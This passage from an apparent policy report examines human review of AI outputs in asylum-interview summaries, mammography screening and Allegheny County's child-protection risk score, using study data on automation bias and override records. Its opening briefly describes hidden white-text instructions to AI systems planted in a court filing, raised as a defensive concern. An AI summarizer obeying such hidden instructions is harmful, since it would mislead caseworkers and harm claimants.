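The version of the transcript matters because claimants can correct it. If a claimant changes a date after the tool has produced the summary, a link in the summary may lead to a passage that no longer matches it, and the system should then produce a new summary. The caseworker also needs to see everything the software read. Hopkins describes a litigant who hid instructions to AI systems in a court filing, in tiny white text on a white background. Hidden instructions are unlikely in a transcript the department produces, but they could work in documents claimants submit.

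Any control over summaries should include links to the source passages, and Oregon's template already asks for sources beside key facts. But the system that wrote the summary may also choose the links, and it can link a statement to a real passage that does not support it. Caseworkers should therefore have to compare statements with the linked passages rather than treat a link as confirmation.

The trigger for full reading is the hardest part to write. A rule that applies "where a refusal is likely" depends on the caseworker's prediction, which may be based on the summary. A tester could not easily prove that the caseworker should have expected a refusal. A clearer rule would make the refusal itself the trigger. The system would block the refusal letter until the caseworker had opened every page and confirmed reading it. The caseworker would have to look again after any new passage or correction.

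A caseworker who opens the full transcript after the summary has suggested a refusal may read mainly to confirm it. The review process could require the caseworker to list the facts that most strongly support the asylum claim, with their passage numbers, before drafting the refusal. In the invented case, the list should include the police visit. A tester could ask a second caseworker who has not seen the summary to make the same list from the same transcript, then compare the two. This would give much better evidence of careful reading than the access log.

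Showing the summary to the claimant or their lawyer before a refusal would let someone who knows the story check it. This would take time, and many claimants would need a translation, but the Home Office could limit the step to proposed refusals. The claimant could then point out the missing police visit before having to appeal.

### How much of the saving survives

In April, Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. This written duty already goes further than the third requirement above. He also said that the department's quality checks cover whether caseworkers have considered all the documents submitted to support a claim.

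The duty is hard to reconcile with the claimed saving. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes came from time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That may be too strong, because a caseworker who returns to a case weeks after the interview might use the summary as a reminder, or read the transcript faster after learning the outline of the story. Some caseworkers in the pilot described it as a refresher. A log of the pages they opened would help show whether they saved time by reading faster or by skipping pages.

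Hopkins notes that if software saves 10 minutes of drafting but an experienced colleague spends 15 minutes checking the result, the work has only shifted to that colleague. National figures do not yet show a gain for asylum either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the campaigners found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Many other changes could explain this, so the figures do not show that the tool slowed decisions.

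Suppose the Home Office decides 1,000 claims, refusing 600 and granting 400. If the summary saves 23 minutes per case, caseworkers save about 383 hours in total. If full reading eliminates the saving in the refusals, and checking the links takes five minutes in each grant, the saving falls to 18 minutes per grant, or 120 hours in total. On the same assumption, full reading in every case would eliminate the saving.

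The 120 hours are one argument for a partial rule, but a better one is that caseworkers may follow it. More than 80 per cent of respondents to the inspectors' survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality, and the department raised its productivity targets in July 2025. Under that pressure, caseworkers required to read everything might just tick a box to say they had. A block on refusal letters would at least enforce the duty to read where a mistake could send someone back to persecution.

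Exempting grants from full reading could make them the easy option, especially for a caseworker who is behind target. In 2025, before the summary tool went live, a Home Office team sampled 47 of 348 grant decisions and found that 37 of them contained too little evidence to support a decision. Tuckett cautions that this was a limited exercise, but it is reason enough not to exempt grants. The department should keep the duty to read everything and enforce it for every refusal and for a random selection of proposed grants. If the system chose one grant in ten, full reading would take another 12 hours in the example, reducing the time saved to 108 hours. Caseworkers should not know which grants the system will select until they have recorded a provisional decision.

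## Breast-cancer screening: competent reviewers and independent judgement

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, sees the source material from the start, whereas an asylum caseworker has to leave the summary and open the transcript. Radiologists are also specialists with years of practice, and researchers can later check their readings against biopsies and cancer registries. Breast screening therefore helps answer two questions about reviewers who already have the evidence: whether they are competent and whether their judgement is their own.

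The worst mistake in breast-cancer screening is usually a missed cancer. The woman receives a normal result, so she has no reason to appeal.

### Double reading, and where the software goes

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists judge the same mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either finds the images suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for more tests.

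Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Double reading also takes far more time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Even two readers miss cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9 to 71.7 per cent for the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

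Researchers have tried AI software at several points in this process:

- **Triage:** the software scores each examination for risk, and those with lower scores get one reader instead of two.
- **Second reader:** the software replaces one of the two radiologists.
- **Third reader:** both radiologists read without the software, but its verdict can also send a case to the consensus conference.
- **Alert:** a warning appears only if a radiologist has called the images normal and the software rates them highly suspicious.

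*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the second-reader design with Google's software and past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Reading time fell by 32 per cent and detection rose by 17.7 per cent. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed from the old. A hospital therefore can't rely on a threshold that worked elsewhere.

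Using software for triage and alerts is more informative about human review than using it to replace a radiologist, because with triage and alerts a radiologist both judges the images and sees the software's assessment of them.

### When the software is wrong

The best-known experiment on this used no real AI system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in the BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category each time. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which established its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

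| Readers' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, so it made sense for them to defer. The study's error rates do not predict those in a clinic, where software should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

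Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how a commercial AI product's real mistakes affected screening readers. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with AI at least six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using AI.

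In 14 other cases, the software had marked something harmless. Readers cleared these women more often with AI than without it (39 per cent against 21), so the false alarms did not mislead them overall. In a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers showed a similar resistance. They rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable whether or not they saw a false AI finding, while inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the false finding and 7 with it. An experienced reader can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has nothing to examine when a mark is missing, much as with the police visit left out of the asylum summary.

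Taib's study was a pilot, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers asked for caution. Forty of the 60 women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Every reader did the AI round second, so something other than the AI could have changed between rounds. A different eye-tracking study, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. Both results can be true because software that directs the eye helps when it marks the cancer but may do harm when it doesn't. An average improvement can therefore hide worse performance in the cases where a human check matters most.

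### Germany: an alert after the first verdict

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the alert design in ordinary practice. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, made by the company Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software.

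A radiologist using the software first read the images. If the radiologist called them normal but the software rated them highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist then either changed the verdict or kept it. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, this happened:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| The software rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called them normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
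| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48 per cent of the alerts they saw, so as a group they neither ignored the software nor simply obeyed it. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers, or 12 per cent of all the cancers that screening found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have called some of the same images suspicious, and one radiologist's suspicion is enough to trigger a consensus conference.

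Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women may have had a cancer that a later examination will reveal, and others were spared unnecessary tests. The researchers expect to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

The software also influenced radiologists before they read an examination. It tagged 59 per cent of the AI group's examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the list of cases waiting to be read. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a high suspicion rating. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls.

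The tag may also have led readers to miss cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software classified as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. The control group found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. These numbers are small, and readers of control examinations could also have seen the tags, because some radiologists looked at the tags, read the "normal" examinations with Vara's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

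This habit put more of the women with cancer in the control group. The researchers had to change their planned analysis and give most weight to readers who contributed to both groups. After that correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate did not rise. Some of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The researchers report several checks that support their correction, but random assignment would have been more convincing, especially because some of the researchers work for Vara.

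PRAIM shows how radiologists in real screening respond to an alert that comes after the first reading. No group saw the same alert before that reading, so the study cannot show how much the delay contributed.

### Sweden: a risk score before the first look

In Sweden's MASAI trial, all the radiologists could see the software's risk score before they judged the images. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only for scores of 8 or more and only after a first look without them.

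Lång and colleagues say they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to recall fewer healthy women when the AI score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. A computer randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, which avoids PRAIM's selection problem. In a safety analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and AI reduced the number of readings by 44.3 per cent.

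The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
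| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had to show that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it did. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.41). The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore describes the count correctly, but the trial did not prove that AI caused the difference. The improvement in sensitivity has better support (p = 0.031), and it also held for invasive cancers alone.

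These results are for radiologists and software together, so they are weaker evidence of how the radiologists used the score. For the highest scores, there is good evidence that the radiologists exercised independent judgement. The researchers told readers to recall women in the highest 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the safety analysis, readers recalled only 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

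Readers found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with low scores, from 1 to 7. That is about one in 5,000, and such rarity can itself reduce attention. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias because the false-positive rate had not risen. But that rate measures only needless recalls, while the readers in Taib's experiment missed cancers. The final results make widespread harm from missed cancers unlikely, although additional cancers found after high scores could mask some missed after low scores.

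### Independence from the software, the colleague and the beneficiary

Rules for human review often require an "independent" reviewer without stating what the reviewer should be independent of. A reviewer is independent of the AI output if they record a judgement before seeing it, and independent of the other reviewer if each records a verdict before seeing the other's. A reviewer is independent of people who profit from a particular result if none of those people controls the reviewer's pay, targets or job.

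| Independence from | PRAIM | MASAI | Which studies test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI output | Alert after the verdict, but "normal" tag before it | Score before the reading, marks after a first look | Small reader experiments only |
| The other reviewer | Separate readings until the consensus conference | Second reader sees the first reader's verdict | None of these |
| Those who gain | Not varied | Not varied | None of these |

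MASAI's second readers saw the first verdict in both groups because this is normal practice in that part of Sweden. The trial therefore cannot show whether separate readings would have caught more cancers. They might have, since radiologists can rely too much on an earlier report, as *Why we still miss breast cancers* warns. The paper describes a 43-year-old woman whose calcium deposits had been interpreted as benign in 2015. Five years later, a different radiologist found them suspicious, and the woman eventually had a mastectomy.

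Two reviewers working separately are also less independent if both see the same AI output. Suppose the software misses 100 cancers. If each reader catches 71 of them without AI, as in Taib's experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 8. If each catches only 39 with AI, both will miss about 37. Real readers tend to find the same cancers difficult, so both totals would be higher, but one wrong output can still weaken both checks. An organisation can avoid this by showing the output to only one of its two reviewers. For 152,970 women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used the software.

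Reviewers' independence from those who gain from their decisions has been studied least. The published statements of interests cover the researchers but not the radiologists' pay or targets. A screening company whose profit grows with each reading it avoids would have a reason to favour fast readers, as Medicare's contractors do to favour denials. The random recheck by outside clinicians suggested for Medicare would also work here, using a sample of the company's normal results.

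### Does judging first help?

Recording a verdict before seeing the AI output should stop a reader from simply copying it, but the reader can still abandon a correct verdict afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the altered advice appeared first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 per cent). When it appeared after their own reading, they revised a correct verdict towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9 per cent).

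The two percentages measure slightly different mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate precisely how much difference judging first makes. They offer little support for the idea that judging first prevents automation bias on its own. Adding heatmaps, which highlight the areas that influenced the software, roughly halved both rates. But the heatmap session came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Filippo Pesapane, who led the experiment, warns elsewhere that a heatmap can also make a wrong assessment more convincing.

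Judging first also leaves evidence. An auditor needs the reviewer's initial verdict on record to tell whether the reviewer agreed with the software or gave in to it, and can then count the changes and check whether they were improvements. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists form a reading before opening the AI output and write one line whenever they overrule the software or defer to it over their own reading.

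The review record should include the reason for any change in a reviewer's assessment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason. A record that separates "I found something new in the image" from "the system disagreed" would help an auditor spot deference to the AI.

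One of two serious objections to judging first is the time it takes. MASAI saved so many readings because the software acted before the radiologists did. Assuming 50 readings an hour, Lång and colleagues estimate that it saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. A programme that required two unaided readings of every mammogram would lose that saving.

Alerts add much less reading time because they appear so rarely. In PRAIM, the median reading took 99 seconds when the software rated the images highly suspicious, 69 seconds more than when it left them unclassified. If each of the 2,233 alerts had added 69 seconds, the total would have been about 43 hours for more than 260,000 women. Showing AI marks from the start also adds reading time. In Taib's experiment, according to AuntMinnie, the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

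The other objection is that people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. Radiologists call this anchoring. Both anchoring and good judgement could explain some of PRAIM's 1,156 rejected alerts, and we can't know the proportions until the follow-up arrives. It would be sensible to have another radiologist, who has seen neither the alert nor the first verdict, read each examination whose alert was rejected. In PRAIM, this would have increased the number of examinations needing another look by less than half a per cent.

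For decisions about people, when the reviewer sees the software's answer should depend on what the organisation wants from the reviewer. If it claims that the reviewer protects people from the software's mistakes, the reviewer should judge first in every case that could end in an adverse decision. If it uses the software mainly to catch the reviewer's mistakes, a late alert is enough, provided that no score or coloured tag reveals the answer beforehand.

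### A competence test with known answers

In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. An auditor can check such a rule in minutes, but years of experience are a crude measure of competence. The trial's 16 radiologists included 12 who read at least 5,000 examinations a year and one who read about 700. The very experienced readers in the Dratsch experiment still followed many wrong suggestions.

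A direct test would measure how well each reviewer performs on finished cases with known answers. Taib's design is a good model because the same people read the same cases without AI and later with it. The test needs three scores for each reviewer: one without AI on cases the software gets wrong, one on those same cases when the reviewer sees the wrong output, and one on cases where the output is right. The third score prevents a reviewer from passing by disagreeing with everything.

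These invented results come from a test with 40 cases that the software gets wrong and 60 that it gets right:

| Reviewer | Wrong-output cases, read without AI | The same cases, read with AI | Right-output cases, read with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 45% | 95% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 90% |

If the software is right 95 per cent of the time in daily work, B will look like the best reviewer, with about 92.5 per cent of cases correct, against 89 for A and 88 for C. But B catches fewer of the software's mistakes than A or C. B has the skill to find them but tends to miss them when the wrong output is on the screen. C lacks that skill, though the output hardly influences C's judgement.

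An organisation could set a pass mark of 70 per cent without AI and allow scores to fall by no more than 15 points when the AI is wrong. Only A would pass. B should have to record a judgement before seeing the AI's output and then retake the test. C needs more training in the work itself before reviewing alone. Both limits are invented, and an organisation should set its own according to the harm a missed error would cause.

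With 40 cases, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the five-point losses for A and C could be chance, but B's 40-point loss could not. Taib's 14 cases with missed cancers were enough to show a pattern across ten readers but would be too few to judge one reader, since each case is worth seven points. If one long test would keep reviewers from their work for too long, an organisation can combine the results of several short ones. Half the reviewers should start with AI and half without it, so that remembering the cases does not favour either condition.

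Outside medicine, the hardest part is establishing the right answers, because a job application has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm them. An employer could use files on which several experienced recruiters agreed after reading them separately without AI, but such files are probably easier than average. The employer should also include some difficult files for which a later event, such as a corrected document, showed the correct decision. Someone with no stake in keeping the system should choose the files and mark the test.

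### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A reviewer who passes a test before the software is introduced may not pass it two years later. The best-known warning comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of examinations without AI in which the 19 doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

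If AI caused this fall, the doctors had lost part of the ability that makes them useful as a check. But the study compared two periods and did not assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workloads could also have affected how many adenomas the doctors found.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

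| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients where needed, the researchers found that neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. They concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

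This is less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and two of them did fewer than 20 examinations in the last period. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but it compared only six doctors.

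The colonoscopy evidence is too mixed to predict what will happen to radiologists, let alone to caseworkers or underwriters. But it is a good reason to repeat the competence test, perhaps every six months, with new cases and always with a part that reviewers do without AI. If an organisation tests reviewers only while they are using the software, it could mistake the software's accuracy for the reviewers' own.

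Regular work without AI may also help to preserve the skill. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether they would read with AI, so they worked without it about half the time. The trial therefore cannot show what happens to readers who use AI every day. An organisation could similarly choose one session in ten at random for work without AI. This would keep reviewers in practice and provide an up-to-date measure of how well they perform without AI.

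## Child-protection risk scores: authority to override and what override records show

A child-protection worker who overrides a risk score seldom gets clear evidence of whether that was right, because there are no findings if nobody investigates the family. A radiologist who rejects an AI alert, by contrast, may learn the answer from a later biopsy. Good overrides are hard to tell from bad ones even in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where several research teams have studied the same child-protection hotline.

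### What the score predicts and what the worker decides

When Allegheny County's hotline receives a report about a child, a call screener recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse as the law defines it, so staff can choose only whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make that choice. The county's Department of Human Services reports a workload of more than 80 decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

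The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to produce a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed screeners the higher of the two scores. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Neither version estimated whether the allegation in the call was true.

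At first, a removal score of 18 or more for any child in the report triggered a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. The county had changed the rules by 2024. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the application defaults to an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven, it defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do.

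In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that federal officials were examining the tool after concerns that it could discriminate against families with disabilities.

### When the tool showed the wrong score

After the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether screeners resist a wrong score. It would be unethical to test this by deliberately showing screeners false scores for real children.

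The researchers recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one shown on the screen. They excluded reports that had no score, required an investigation, or belonged to an open one, which left 11,802 reports. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All those flagged "mandatory" on the screen | 66% |
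| Those flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers were best at spotting scores that were too low. They sent reports that deserved the mandatory flag for investigation about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15 per cent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

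Workers also took the tool into account. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent after the launch, but it rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct score was high enough to meet the mandatory threshold.

The results for scores that were too high are less reassuring. Outside the highest band, workers investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as others with the same displayed score. More than half of the families flagged by mistake still faced an investigation, though some may have needed one for reasons the score did not cover. In a later analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in cases where closing the report required a supervisor's approval. This requirement may have discouraged workers from disagreeing with the score, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the high score itself in these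 data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two main reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had heard the allegation and could open the correct records, so they did not depend on the faulty inputs. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners hired since then may be less able to notice a wrong score, but the study cannot establish whether they are. The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

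### The dispute over racial disparities

Researchers disagree about whether the tool or its users deserve credit for reducing racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the workers' decisions with a simulation in which the tool decided alone:

| Decisions | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
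|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, perhaps partly because they discounted old records. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker dismisses a prison term from ten years earlier as having "nothing to do with what's going on today".

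In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions before and after its introduction, using data from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The researchers estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

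Independent support is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect on disparities over a shorter period. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a county-commissioned Stanford University study, which estimated that the gap in investigations fell by about a third. The summary does not mark this result as statistically significant, and the county had also changed other policies. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20 per cent where staff used the tool, but it also fell by 18.4 per cent for reports that the law required staff to investigate.

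The two camps are answering different questions, and both could be right. The tool may have made workers more consistent, and workers may have prevented much of the disparity the tool would have caused on its own. But a smaller disparity does not prove that workers overrode the score for the right families.

Cheng, Stapleton and their colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, compared with 46.5 per cent for workers using it. The county then told them that the identifier they had used to tell children apart contained erroneous duplicates. It supplied an identifier with fewer duplicates and a new marker for families who already had an open case. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool alone and 50.4 per cent for workers using it. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.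 An organisation that keeps poor override records could reach the wrong answer in the same way.

### Why an override rate proves little

Even the rate at which staff overrode the mandatory flag is uncertain. An early study that the county cites put it at about a quarter. The 66 per cent investigation rate in De-Arteaga's data implies an override rate of 34 per cent. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61 per cent agreement between December 2016 and November 2018, which implies an override rate of 39 per cent. The periods differ, and the counting rules may too.

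Even a precise override rate would not show whether the overrides were good decisions. In an invented example, two teams each review the same 1,000 cases, and the AI output is wrong in 80 of them. Each team overrides the output in 60 cases, a rate of 6 per cent.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that were right | 50 | 6 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 10 | 54 |
| AI errors left uncorrected | 30 | 74 |
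| Total errors after review | 40 | 128 |
| Catch rate | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |

If each case has only two possible decisions, a right override removes one error and a wrong override adds one:

errors after review = AI errors − right overrides + wrong overrides

For Team A this gives 80 − 50 + 10 = 40, half as many errors as the AI made. For Team B it gives 80 − 6 + 54 = 128, so the organisation would have made fewer errors without any review. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

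Counting errors this way assumes that every error does equal harm. Suppose that all of Team B's overrides began investigations the AI had advised against, and that leaving a child in danger is ten times as harmful as investigating a safe family. The six correct overrides then prevent 60 units of harm and the 54 wrong ones cause 54, so the overrides prevent slightly more harm than they cause. If the same overrides had closed reports, they would have caused 540 units of harm and prevented six. The log must therefore record the direction of each override, and the organisation should decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before it looks at the results.

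To measure what share of a team's overrides were right, someone has to establish the correct decision in the 60 overridden cases. The catch rate takes more work to measure, because the errors reviewers missed are among the 940 cases where they agreed with the AI. Suppose a tester checks a random 200 of Team A's 940 agreements and finds six errors. That suggests about 28 errors in all, and a catch rate of 50 ÷ (50 + 28), or 64 per cent. With only six errors in the sample, however, the uncertainty is wide, from roughly 45 to 83 per cent. To reduce it, the organisation can check more agreements or plant a known number of errors.

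In child protection, the correct decision is hard to determine. If a screener investigates despite a low score, the investigator's findings provide some evidence. If the screener closes a report despite a high score, the county can watch for new reports or hospital visits, but their absence may only mean that nobody noticed the harm. Removal from home is also a poor test of the decision because an investigation makes removal more likely. A better method would be to have experienced workers re-decide a random sample of overrides and agreements, without seeing the score or the first decision, and to compare their answers with later events. Disagreement between these workers would also show how many cases have no clear answer.

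### Do overrides improve decisions?

Bail judges face the same gap in the evidence, since nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to deal with this and found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. An organisation with reviewers like these could reduce its errors by allowing fewer overrides.

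*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that on other tasks, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An organisation deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs a different comparison, between the AI with reviewers and the AI alone, because the combination can do better than the AI even if it does worse than the people would alone.

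The best defence of overrides is that reviewers may have aims the score leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on shop managers who changed software-generated stock orders to account for handling costs the software left out. Such changes could look like mistakes if judged only by the software's objective. Similarly, a judge might release a defendant despite a higher risk because detention would leave a child without a carer. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging child-protection workers by the tool's measures to scoring someone at "a game they are not actually playing".

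This defence is sound only if the organisation accepts the aim and the reviewer records it when making the decision. Otherwise, a manager can excuse any bad override afterwards by claiming some unmeasured benefit. A hotline could list permitted reasons for overrides, such as a recently completed investigation of the same incident. A tester could then check whether that investigation took place and covered the incident.

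Some evidence suggests that a risk score can help workers improve outcomes other than the one it predicts. A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, randomized child-protection workers' access to a risk score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access also reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, possibly because the score freed screeners to concentrate on other details in the allegation. The trial tested access to the score, so it does not show whether individual overrides were right.

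Allegheny's results are more encouraging than those for bail judges, perhaps because the faulty scores conflicted with records the workers could open. An override based on a fact the system missed is more likely to be right than one based on a general impression of the person. An organisation should measure the two kinds separately, and could restrict overrides without new facts if they repeatedly make decisions worse.

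### Making the authority usable

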